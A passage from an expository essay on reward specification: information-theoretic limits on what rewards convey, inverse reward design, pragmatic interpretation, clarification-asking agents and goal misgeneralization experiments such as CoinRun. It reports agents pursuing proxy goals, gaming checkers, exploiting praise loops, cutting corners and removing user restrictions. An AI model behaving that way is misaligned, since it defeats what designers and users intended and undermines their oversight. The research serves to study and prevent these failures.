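By this measure, known as mutual information, the synonyms convey all 3 bits and the random phrases convey none. The measure also explains why "go to the block" is a good instruction. Describing every breath would add entropy, but the extra bits would be about walking rather than where to go.

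*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses mutual information to measure how much information an agent's proxy reward contains about the reward the designer wants. If the designer sends a message of k bits and the agent constructs its reward function from that message, the function cannot contain more than k bits about what the designer wants. Someone who answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions about their preferences therefore conveys at most 1,000 bits. The paper argues that safe behaviour would require impractically many bits. The limit applies to messages in any medium, so words help only if they convey more of what matters for the same effort.

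A reward function can express a lot even though each reward is a single number, because it assigns a number to every situation. In a maze of 100 squares, a function that assigns each square either 0 or 1 can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, so choosing one conveys 100 bits. An instruction of six words, drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000, can convey at most about 60 bits. Intrinsic compression does affect tasks that no Markov reward can express, but a Markov reward can express the task of fetching a coin.

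The agent normally receives only the reward function's values for the squares it visits in the mazes the designer built, not the function itself. An agent that could read the code for the CoinRun reward would find that it mentions the coin but not the wall. That information is lost when training replaces the function with a sample of its values.

### Eight possible goals

Suppose a room contains eight objects: a key and a ball in each combination of color (red or blue) and size (large or small). The designer wants the agent to reach one of them, and each is equally likely to be the target, so the agent starts with 3 bits of uncertainty about the target. Reaching it earns a reward of 10.

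| What the agent receives | Goals that still fit | Information about the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of episodes with all eight objects on one square | 8 | 0 bits |
| One episode with the red objects on one square and the blue ones on another | 4 | 1 bit |
| The instruction "fetch the red key" | 2 | 2 bits |
| The same instruction, then an episode that separates large objects from small ones | 1 | 3 bits |

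When all the objects are on one square, the agent earns 10 for going there, whichever object the designer had in mind. The agent learns no more about the goal from a thousand such episodes than from one, and a denser reward would help no more than it did with the coin. Three well-chosen episodes, one separating the objects by colour, one by shape and one by size, identify the goal without a verbal description.

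How much the agent learns from an episode also depends on how evenly the episode divides the goals. Suppose one object is on its own and the agent goes to it. It has a one in eight chance of being right, in which case it learns all 3 bits. Otherwise it eliminates only one goal and learns about 0.19 bits. On average it learns 0.54 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. The bits from different sources also don't simply add up. After the instruction "fetch the red key", an episode that separates red from blue gives the agent no new information.

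These figures describe an ideal learner that considers all eight goals and eliminates those that don't fit. An ordinary neural network ends up with one policy, which might be "go to the square where everything is". The figure for the instruction assumes that the agent already knows what "red" and "key" mean. If it had seen those words only in episodes where all the objects shared a square, the words would fit all eight goals equally well and convey 0 bits. The advantage of words therefore depends on knowledge from elsewhere, for which Starace relied on progress in language models.

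### One bit per episode

Researchers who train language models have also counted bits to find out how much a model can learn from rewards. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and the company Thinking Machines argue that a model learns about one bit per episode when the reward comes only at the end. LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains a much smaller set of additional numbers. Schulman wanted to explain why the smallest version of LoRA did as well as training the whole model when both used reinforcement learning on mathematics.

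The argument concerns policy gradient methods, the usual kind for language models, in which each attempt changes the model by

update = direction × advantage

The direction is the change that would make the attempt more likely, and it may have billions of components. The advantage is a single number for how much better the attempt scored than others on the same problem. The model wrote the attempt without knowing how the reward function would score it, so only the advantage, not the direction, can carry new information about that function. If the advantage can take B values, it carries at most log₂ B bits, which is 1 bit when attempts are scored only as right or wrong.

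In one of Schulman's experiments, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, so the rewards provided at most 320,000 bits of information. The smallest LoRA for that model has about 3 million trainable numbers, more than enough to store that much. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million episodes, which provided at most 5.3 million bits. If each problem has only one right answer, the limit for Schulman's experiment is lower. The 32 attempts at a problem produce at most 32 different answers, and either one of them is right or none is, so there are at most 33 possible results. That comes to about 5 bits per problem, or 50,000 for the whole experiment.

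The claim has become standard advice, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* repeats it in its guidance on choosing the size of a LoRA. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord compares reinforcement learning with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) of existing text. Ord estimates that each token provides up to 16 bits early in pre-training and about 3 bits later. A model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before it receives a reward gets less than 0.0001 bits per token, and on tasks that take a million tokens it gets a hundredth of that.

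A success-or-failure reward conveys at most one bit per episode, which happens when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, an attempt conveys about 0.01 bits on average, because failure is expected. If it never succeeds, as with the ten-branch graph, it gets 0 bits. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports 60 small training runs on memorising a number between 1 and N. Theory predicts that a learner that is shown the number needs a fixed number of episodes, while one that is told only "right" or "wrong" needs a number that grows with N, and the results matched this prediction.

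Training can also extract far less information from a reward than the maximum. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) considers tasks whose true-or-false answer depends on only a few of many inputs. With a final reward alone, the policy gradient contains almost no information about which inputs matter, even though the reward function can in principle distinguish the candidate sets of inputs.

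*STRIDE* (2026) restates the complaint in terms of compression. A right-or-wrong reward assigns the same number to solutions that fail for different reasons, so it gives the model no information about where its solution went wrong or why.

### How training works with so little information

Reinforcement learning has greatly improved language models at mathematics and programming, so rewards that carry few bits evidently don't prevent success. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small a change to a model can be. They developed a version of LoRA that can train as few as one parameter and applied it to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion. Before training, the model solved 76% of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

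| Numbers trained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training on worked solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The improvement they produce depends partly on how one measures the starting point. In another comparison by Morris and colleagues, the untrained model solves 88.2% of the GSM8K problems, and a version with 13 trained numbers solves 91.8%. Harder problems give a better indication of the improvement. Across six sets of mathematics problems, the average score rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 trained numbers and to 55.2 with all 7.6 billion trained, so the 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the full improvement.

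Morris and colleagues suggest that the few bits in a reward contain unusually little irrelevant information. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and features unrelated to success occur in both good and bad attempts. Over many attempts their effects cancel out, while those of useful features accumulate. A worked solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so a model that learns to reproduce it has to store the wording along with the method. The comparison is imperfect because the solutions in the supervised runs did not come from the model itself. Ord similarly accepts that success or failure is nearly always relevant to a task, whereas much of the text on the internet is of little value.

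The other explanation is that the model already had most of the ability it needed. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was there and that training changed only the style, for instance by making answers longer. Meta's Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well, which is some evidence for this, since Qwen may have seen similar problems before. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also treats reinforcement learning as selection among existing abilities. In its experiments, a small LoRA learned to imitate a model that had been through reinforcement learning. It matched that model's accuracy with only 100 problems and less than 0.5% of the original model's parameters. All these results are about mathematics, and Morris and colleagues say that they may not carry over to science or creative writing.

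Reinforcement learning isn't inherently limited to one bit per episode. Grading partial success would raise the limit, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few bits from a finely graded score. Schulman notes that an agent that also learns to predict its observations could gain much more information from each episode.

### Bits about the method and bits about the goal

An agent can learn a lot about how to succeed without learning anything about which goal its designer meant. According to Schulman, the bits in an episode are information about which of several possible reward functions the agent faces. In mathematics, those functions differ in which answers they accept, so the bits help the agent find the right answers. But the bits cannot distinguish functions that give the same rewards throughout training, like the two in CoinRun.

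The goals "give the correct answer" and "give the answer that the checker will accept" earn the same reward on every problem as long as the checker makes no mistakes in training. In that case, a run of 5.3 million episodes could provide up to 5.3 million bits about how to solve problems but 0 bits about which of the two goals to pursue. Marking every line of the solution would address the criticism in *STRIDE*, but it would not separate the goals either if those marks were also always correct. The instruction "fetch the red key", by contrast, conveys 2 bits about the goal and nothing about how to achieve it.

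A mathematical guarantee of good performance on new problems wouldn't show which of the two goals a model has learned. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same tiny updates to derive such guarantees. A change of a few bytes is too small to store thousands of answers, so a model that does well on its training problems should do about as well on others. But these guarantees normally assume that the new problems come from the same source as the training problems. If the two goals never diverge on problems from that source, a model with either goal meets the guarantee.

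The 13-number result suggests that choosing the intended goal might take very little information. A language model already has concepts of a key and of a correct answer, so a few bits might be enough to select the right concept. Those bits still have to come from an instruction or an episode that distinguishes the intended goal from others.

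## The view that a specification is evidence to be interpreted

An agent can often learn more from a reward by considering why somebody chose it. On the interpretive view, a reward is evidence of what its designer wanted, as a demonstration or an instruction is, and the agent should act on its best reading of that evidence. A literal agent instead treats the reward as the definition of its task and collects as much of it as possible. Psychology provides some support for the interpretive view, because people who teach with rewards seem to expect their pupils to interpret the rewards.

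### Praise that traps a maximiser

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) compared two ways of learning from a teacher's feedback. A reward-maximising learner tries to collect as much feedback reward as it can, so it values an action by the discounted total it expects from then on, assuming it acts optimally afterwards.

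An action-signalling learner treats feedback as a comment on whether the action was correct. It considers every policy the teacher might have in mind and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule (∝ means "is proportional to"):

P(policy | history) ∝ P(policy) × P(first feedback | policy) × P(second feedback | policy) × …

Praise is likely if the teacher's policy includes the praised action and unlikely if it doesn't.

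The experiments used a virtual dog on a grid of nine tiles. The dog started at the bottom left and was supposed to reach a house at the top right by going up twice and then right twice. It had to stay out of a garden, which covered the four tiles at the bottom right. Teachers responded to each move on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), nothing (0) and praise (0.5) to treats (1).

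Suppose a teacher praises every correct step, including any step out of the garden, scolds every wrong one and gives treats at the house. Walking straight home earns three praises and the treats, for a total reward of 2.5, and ends the day. But the dog can instead go up, up, right, down into the garden, down again and left to where it started. That circuit earns four praises and two scoldings, for a net reward of 1. Three circuits earn more than going home, and the dog can keep repeating them. The coin-seeking agent shuttled between two squares for the same reason.

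The same feedback works well for an action-signalling learner. There are 2,592 policies that assign one move to each tile. If the teacher makes no mistakes, praise for the four correct steps rules out all but 72 of them, and all 72 take the dog straight home.

In Experiment 1a, 39 people recruited online responded to 24 separate moves, each by a different dog. They also judged whether a dog would like certain sequences of feedback. For example, 25 thought it would prefer two scoldings followed by two praises to nothing. By their own judgements, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would want to repeat. The six-step circuit earned an average of +1.20. The labels on the scale made little difference. In a follow-up, 36 of 40 people created a loop when the options were physical, such as a shock or a biscuit, and 35 of 40 when they were verbal.

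Only some of these teachers behaved as the signalling model predicts. Ho and colleagues found that one group of 15 rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, while another group of 16 rewarded any step onto a path tile, even a step backwards. The second pattern also creates loops, but it is a poor signal of which move is correct. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people don't design incentives for a maximiser than that they all send the same kind of message.

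Experiment 3 tested whether teachers would notice the loop once a dog began to exploit it, using learners that responded to feedback as it came. In each of three versions, 180 people each taught one of six learners over ten game days of up to ten steps. Four of the learners were reward-maximising and two were action-signalling. People believed that their bonus depended on how well the learner did alone afterwards. They taught all the learners to stay on the path, but were much more successful at getting the action-signalling learners to go inside the house. The maximisers tended to stay outside collecting praise.

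The teachers did not respond by cutting the praise for intermediate steps. In the first version, they gave slightly more of it to the maximisers that planned ahead, which were best able to exploit it. The task was feasible, since simulated teachers who rewarded only the arrival and punished wrong turns succeeded with all six learners. The results were similar when the learner was a four-year-old boy on his way to the bathroom.

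These people may well have failed to work out how an unfamiliar algorithm learns. In another experiment, with a dog programmed to improve whatever the teacher did, people did reduce their praise over time, and after seven perfect days the six-step circuit no longer earned a clearly positive total reward. But a designer who wants ordinary people to train an agent must plan for the feedback they actually give, whatever their reasons.

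An interpreted reward can also affect behavior after it stops. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Allen, whose mentor praises him for short, clear sentences. If Allen took the praise as information about good writing, he would have a reason to keep writing that way after the mentor stopped reading his work, which he would not have if he wrote that way only to earn praise.

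### Working back from the written reward

Most designers write a reward function in advance instead of responding to each action. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) ask what an agent should infer from such a function. In their example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that produces this behaviour on the terrain she has in mind. She doesn't consider that the robot might meet lava, so her reward reflects no view about lava.

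The method's one assumption is that the more a reward leads to behaviour Alice really wants in the environment she has in mind, the more likely she is to write it. It doesn't assume that the reward is right in other environments. This seems a fair description of how designers work, since even experts tend to adjust a reward by trial and error until the agent behaves well in the environment they are using.

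Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on each terrain. Let w be the list of true weights, and let φ be the average feature counts when an agent follows the written reward in Alice's environment. Multiplying each count by its weight and adding up the results gives w·φ, the true value of that behaviour. The assumption then becomes

P(written reward | w) ∝ exp(β × w·φ)

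where β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. If β is 0, she writes at random and her reward is no evidence of anything. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the agent's belief about the true weights, known as the posterior:

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

The normalising term Z(w) sums exp(β × w·φ′) over every reward Alice could have written, where φ′ is the behaviour that each reward would have produced. It measures how well all these behaviours would have done if w were the true reward.

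Without this term, the agent would favour any theory that assigns a high value to every outcome. Suppose Alice had only two rewards to choose from, one leading to a dirt path and one to a grass path, and she chose the first. On theory A, the dirt path is worth 2 and the grass path 0. On theory B, both are worth 102. With β at 1, the unnormalised score is e² for theory A and e¹⁰² for theory B, even though Alice would have no reason to prefer dirt if theory B were true. Dividing by Z makes the scores e²/(e² + e⁰), about 0.88, for theory A and exactly 0.5 for theory B. If the two theories were equally probable at first, the agent now gives theory A a probability of 64%.

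No behaviour in Alice's environment touches lava, so changing lava's weight changes neither w·φ nor Z(w), and the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior. The agent has learned a lot about dirt and grass but remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. A literal agent would instead treat the weight Alice accidentally gave lava as the one she intended.

The agent still has to decide what to do. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, a short route takes six steps, two of them on lava, and a long route takes ten steps, all on dirt. The agent assigns equal probability to three possible weights for lava.

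| Weight of each lava step | Short route through lava | Long route around it |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −26 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| +10 | 14 | −10 |

On average, the short route scores −6 and the long one −10, so an agent that maximises its average score walks into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the average is the same as planning with the average weights, so it ignores the agent's uncertainty. Their agent draws samples from the posterior and plans for the worst of them, so it goes round the lava.

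A worst-case planner needs a reference point to compare each option with, because subtracting the same constant from every option's features can change its choices. Of the reference points tested, the agent's typical behaviour in training worked best. The agent then tends to fall back on that behaviour, which is sensible when the new environment still allows it.

The method was tested on small maps. The training maps contained only dirt, grass and the target, while about 5% of the test map was lava. The interpretive agent stepped on lava less often than an agent that planned with the written reward. This also held in harder versions where the agent had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers per square. When the written reward depended on a classifier that had never seen lava, every method did worse, partly because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

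Another version of the experiment resembles CoinRun. Two sensors gave matching terrain readings throughout training, but on the test map some squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A literal agent may head for these squares if they are closer. The interpretive agent took into account that a reward based on either sensor would have produced the same training behaviour, and went to a target that registered on both.

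That caution has a drawback. Inverse reward design uses the written reward only through the behaviour it produces in training, so it does not use the evidence in the CoinRun reward's code, which refers only to the coin. The agent would remain as unsure about coins and walls as it was at the start, unless its prior favoured coins. That uncertainty is reasonable for a weight on lava that Alice never thought about, but much less reasonable for a coin that the designer named deliberately.

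The method also takes a lot of computation. Calculating Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward Alice might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. In one approximation, the agent works out the behaviour that the written reward produces in training and treats it as if Alice had demonstrated it β times. They also assume that the reward is linear in the features and that the prior gives some weight to a reward close to the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes the linearity assumption by allowing any family of true rewards for which the agent can approximate the Bayesian calculation.

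More recent work remains cautious without modeling the designer. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible rewards, defined as those sufficiently correlated with the true one.

### What a helpful speaker would say

Listeners interpret words in a similar way. If somebody says some of the apples are red, people usually conclude that some are not, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Linguists call this pragmatic inference.

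*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) applies this view to rewards, using the example of a guide who advises mushroom pickers. Each of the nine types of mushroom combines one of three colours with one of three textures. Green adds 2 to a mushroom's value and blue subtracts 2, while spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1. Red colouring and solid texture don't change the value. The guide knows these values and can see the first patch of three mushrooms, but not the later patches. The guide makes a single remark, and the horizon H is the number of patches where the picker will then choose a mushroom.

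The guide can give an instruction ("take the spotted red one") or describe the reward ("blue is −2"). A literal picker follows an instruction if that mushroom is there and otherwise picks at random. After a description, the picker changes their belief about that one feature and picks accordingly. The guide rates each possible remark by the reward the picker can then expect:

utility = (1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in a later patch

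The guide usually chooses the remark with the highest utility, with some random error. Take a first patch that contains a spotted red mushroom worth 1, a spotted blue one worth −1 and a solid red one worth 0. If the picker always acts on their best guess and later patches are random, the expected rewards are:

| Remark | This patch | A later patch | Total over 1, 2 and 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
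| "Take the spotted red one" | 1 | 0.25 | 1, 1.25, 1.75 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.5, 1.46, 3.39 |
| "Green is +2" | 0 | 1.29 | 0, 1.29, 3.86 |

The instruction is best if the picker will visit only this patch. If the picker will visit two patches, the guide should warn against blue, and if four, the guide should mention green, even though nothing green is in sight. Instructions therefore suit close supervision, while descriptions suit an agent that must act alone. Words also have an advantage over the written rewards in inverse reward design, because a speaker who thinks of something absent from the training environment can mention it, as Alice could by saying that lava is bad.

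A pragmatic listener reasons backwards from the remark to the values that would have made it worth choosing:

P(values | remark, patch, H) ∝ P(remark | values, patch, H) × P(values)

For instance, if the guide mentions green when no green mushroom is in sight, the listener can infer that colour matters a lot and that the advice is meant for later patches.

Sumers and colleagues tested the speaker model on 99 people, who each advised 28 imaginary tourists. Almost all of them gave both instructions and descriptions, but they favoured instructions for tourists who would visit one patch and descriptions for those who would visit two or four. In the model, a speaker who cares only about results may exaggerate, for instance by calling spots +2 when they are worth +1. People often chose the true description even when the exaggeration would have earned the tourist more.

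Some alignment researchers propose that an agent should interpret everything it receives from people using a "communication prior", the assumption that somebody chose the message in order to be understood. Suppose a room contains a red key, a red ball and a blue ball, and a speaker has to indicate one of them by saying only "red", "blue", "key" or "ball". Taken literally, "red" fits two objects. But someone who wanted the key would have said "key", which fits nothing else, so "red" must mean the red ball.

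In the most ambitious version, the agent would treat even its own program as a message from its designers and correct small mistakes in it. This works only if the agent starts with an accurate enough model of people, because an agent that may reinterpret every part of its program has no fixed rules to fall back on. People don't plan their words through many levels of reasoning, so an agent that assumed they did would find meanings they never intended.

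### Many rewards fit the same evidence

Interpretation is limited by the available evidence. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent watches a person's behaviour and infers the reward they are pursuing. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons why behaviour never uniquely identifies the reward. A reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, including whatever the person did. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best. Finally, the observed behaviour may be optimal under two substantively different rewards, such as one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end.

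More data of the same kind may not be enough to identify the intended reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues analysed demonstrations, comparisons between trajectories and other common sources of evidence in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), and found that several rewards often fit equally well even with unlimited data.

One reply is that the agent often doesn't need a unique answer. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that to find the best policy, an agent can learn any reward with the same best policies as the true one. An agent that doesn't know whether its owner's reward for a clean floor is 10 or 20 can still clean the floor. This works as long as the agent stays in the environment where the evidence came from. It doesn't help the robot that meets lava, because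 two rewards with the same best policies on dirt and grass can lead to opposite behavior on lava.

Evidence from more varied tasks would help an agent infer what a person wants. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers a person whose unknown preferences apply in every task, on top of a known reward specific to each task. One task isn't enough to identify those preferences. But if two sets of preferences lead to the same best policies in every possible task, they differ only by a constant, which doesn't matter. An agent could therefore in principle learn everything it needs from enough different tasks, though in practice someone has to include the tasks that distinguish between the remaining possible preferences.

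### Misreading the speaker

An interpretive agent needs a model of how people choose what to say or do, and a wrong model can do more harm than a simple one. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates this with a robot that watches a person walk to a goal and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If the grass is allowed, a person who is just walking takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a person trying to teach the robot always takes the grass. If the grass is not allowed, both keep to the pavement.

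Suppose the robot starts with equal odds that grass is allowed or forbidden, then sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes that the person is just walking, puts the chance that grass is allowed at one in three. A pedagogic robot, which assumes that the person is teaching, puts that chance at zero. It is wrong if the person was just walking and grass was allowed.

Milli and Dragan prove that this mismatch is always the worse one. They treat the situation as a game in which the person and the robot share a payoff but only the person knows the reward. The four pairings rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

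1. a teaching person and a pedagogic robot;
2. a teaching person and a literal robot;
3. a person who isn't teaching and a literal robot;
4. a person who isn't teaching and a pedagogic robot.

The proof has three steps. The first pairing is at least as good as the second because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a teaching person. The second is at least as good as the third because teaching a literal robot is assumed to be no worse than not teaching it. The third is at least as good as the fourth because the literal robot is the best response to someone who isn't teaching.

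They then used recordings of 60 people walking across coloured tiles, where each colour was either safe or carried a penalty. Some of the people were trying to show another person which colours were safe. Even with these teachers, the literal robot inferred the right reward at least as often as the pedagogic one, although the proof implies that the pedagogic robot should do better. One reason is that people vary, and the teaching model was the better description of only 70% of those asked to teach. In simulations, a similar mix of people reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90%, which explains only part of the gap.

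Predicting human behaviour better doesn't necessarily help a robot infer people's goals. A model can predict well because it is accurate about actions that people take whatever their goal, but those actions don't help the robot tell goals apart. When Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a model that predicted the teachers' behaviour much better, its inferences did not improve. They warn designers against replacing the hard problem of specifying an objective with the possibly harder problem of specifying how humans behave.

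This is a strong reason to prefer modest interpretations of behaviour to elaborate theories of what people mean, but it does not support maximising a written reward. The literal robot in these experiments also treats behaviour as evidence and infers the reward behind it. It just assumes that the person isn't trying to teach it.

*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) found a similar risk in simulations of mushroom picking. When the speaker was thinking only of the current patch, a listener who assumed that the speaker had many patches in mind read too much into the advice and did worse than a literal listener. The remedy was for the listener to infer the speaker's horizon, meaning how many patches the speaker had in mind, together with the mushrooms' values. An instruction suggests a short horizon and a description a long one, so the form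 of a remark is a clue to how widely it applies.

In the experiment with 99 people, this remedy worked well. The following rewards are averages for later patches.

| Listener | Reward in a later patch |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pragmatic, always assumes one patch | 0.83 |
| Pragmatic, always assumes four patches | 0.91 |
| Pragmatic, knows the true number | 0.93 |
| Pragmatic, infers the number | 0.94 |

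Even the listeners with a fixed assumption did better than the literal one. The listener that inferred the horizon slightly outperformed the one that knew it, probably because people did not follow the theory exactly. Advice also helped learners that went on to learn by trial and error. Over 25 further choices, a learner without advice scored 12.1 points less than the best possible choices would have, one that took the advice literally scored 10.2 less, and one that inferred the horizon scored 9.6 less. The setting used a small menu of remarks whose meanings everyone knew, so these gains show that pragmatic inference can work, but not that it will work in ordinary conversation.

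### Asking instead of guessing

The worst-case planner that avoids lava would also walk round an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the main solution to be follow-up questions to the designer. In the example with two routes, an agent that could ask about lava would take the long route if lava was worth −10 and the short one otherwise. It would score −0.7 on average, compared with −6 for the agent that maximises its average without asking and −10 for the cautious one. A question is therefore worth asking if the interruption costs less than about 5 points. (An agent can also ask a mentor for help whenever a situation looks unfamiliar, without modelling anyone's intentions.)

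Interpreting specifications has become a practical problem because users now give language models tasks in a sentence or two. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) compares a user's prompt to a proxy reward. The prompt omits requirements the user took for granted and options they had already rejected, so an agent can follow it to the letter and still defeat its purpose. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when its words and the available context together don't determine which actions the user wants. By this definition, the same sentence can be clear in one conversation and underspecified in another.

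An agent that receives such a request can ask a question, state an assumption and proceed, or carry on without noticing the gap. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) uses these three categories to classify the behaviour of research agents. Stating an assumption takes little of the user's time and lets them correct it, but the correction may come too late if the agent has already deleted a file.

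Models ask for clarification too rarely. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises several earlier tests. In one, all ten language models tested asked too little, and the problem got worse as conversations went on. In another, agents tended to invent missing details they needed to operate a tool. *LHAW* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks with information removed, reports cases in which they cut corners, removed restrictions or expressed frustration with the user.

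*Asking What Matters* (2026) tested agents that could question a simulated user before starting software tasks. Performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions, because the additional answers contained irrelevant or unusable information. A model trained to ask about things that mattered to the task, and that the user could answer, matched GPT-5's score of 36.8% while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the agent similarly asks only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal.

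Telling a model to ask when in doubt does not seem to be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted this way either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They trained a model with two rewards instead. One measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a separate, fixed model assigns to the correct answer. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, for example, the reply has supplied 2 bits of information. The other encourages the model to ask when a request is ambiguous and to answer when it is clear. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model did better than larger competitors on three sets of questions.

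The first reward requires the correct answer to each question in advance, and the second requires a label for whether the request is ambiguous. Li and colleagues could obtain both for questions about tables and passages of text. Nobody has such labels for open-ended work, where users may not know what they want until they see a first attempt, so a reward for asking good questions is as hard to specify there as the task itself.

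## The view that training situations decide which goal is learned

A designer can also leave the specification as it is and change what the agent encounters in training. Supporters of this approach argue that the goal an agent learns depends mainly on its training situations. If the intended goal and a proxy goal require the same behaviour in all of them, a correct reward does not distinguish between the two goals. Which one the agent learns then depends on biases that come from its network structure, the training algorithm and its earlier learning.

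Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. First, training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in new places, since otherwise it memorises moves and fails there. Second, a proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not later. Nearly every realistic task meets both conditions, so the outcome depends mostly on which goal is easier to learn. They expect this to be the proxy when it rests on simpler features or is rewarded more often. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

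### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. The obstacles and enemies changed from level to level, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the training did not distinguish the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the end of the level.

They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents much less likely to run past a moved coin, and larger shares helped further. They counted a failure only when the agent missed the coin and reached the end, not when it died on the way. Because an agent running right sometimes hits the coin by accident, they also measured how often it would hit an invisible one. Even agents that had never seen a moved coin missed it slightly less often than they would have missed an invisible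 one, so they may have learned a weak attraction to coins. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found no such attraction. Their agent got almost the same reward whether or not it could see the coin.

In that replication, placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in the test levels. Varying the goal's position helped less in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. The cheese was originally in the top right corner during training, and when they varied its position within a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. One possible reason is that a detour to the corner is short when the cheese is nearby, so the agent loses little reward by relying on location.

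The CoinRun agent also provides good evidence that something other than the reward determined the proxy. The training algorithm uses two linked networks, an actor that selects moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. But when the experimenters made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there. Although the two networks had trained on the same levels with the same reward, the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to go right.

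### Following the wrong guide

The agent that followed a bot around the coloured spheres, even in the wrong order, is a more natural example because nobody set out to make it fail. During training, its partner sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, so the agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order and continue alone. No partner ever took a wrong order, so while one was present, following it was the same as visiting the spheres in the right order.

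Shah and colleagues note that the reward depended only on the agent's own visits. But the agent also had to learn to predict its partner's position, which may have made following easier to learn. The team that built the agent proposed training it with a wider range of partners so it would learn to choose whom to follow.

Some training situations can separate the goals too weakly for an agent to learn the intended one. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned 1 for each apple it collected and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters but earned nothing. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around them. In 200-step tests, they kept collecting shields after most of the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. The reward contained the information they needed, but an agent that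 always preferred shields still did well in a short episode. Training on 100-step episodes solved the problem without any change to the reward.

The same thing can happen without any reward. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which the model asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. When the expression was 6 + 2, Gopher asked what 6 was. The prompt included an instruction to give the answer once the value of every variable was known, but in all ten examples, questions came before the answer.

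### Searching for the levels that matter

A designer who knows about the coin can move it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a method that automatically searches for levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one, without requiring the designer to know what the proxy goal is.

Ordinary training can leave a proxy goal in place because it maximises average reward. Suppose that reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, ignoring discounting, and that the cheese is in the corner in 999 of every 1,000 mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.999 out of a possible 1. Training rarely finds the best policy, and if it stops within 0.001 of the best, it may stop at this one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the share of levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal is no larger than the margin by which training falls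 short of the best average reward, some policy within that margin pursues the proxy perfectly after training. The theorem shows that training can produce such a policy but doesn't establish how likely this is.

The alternative uses regret, which is how much the agent loses by not following the best policy for a level:

regret = best possible return in the level − the agent's return in the level

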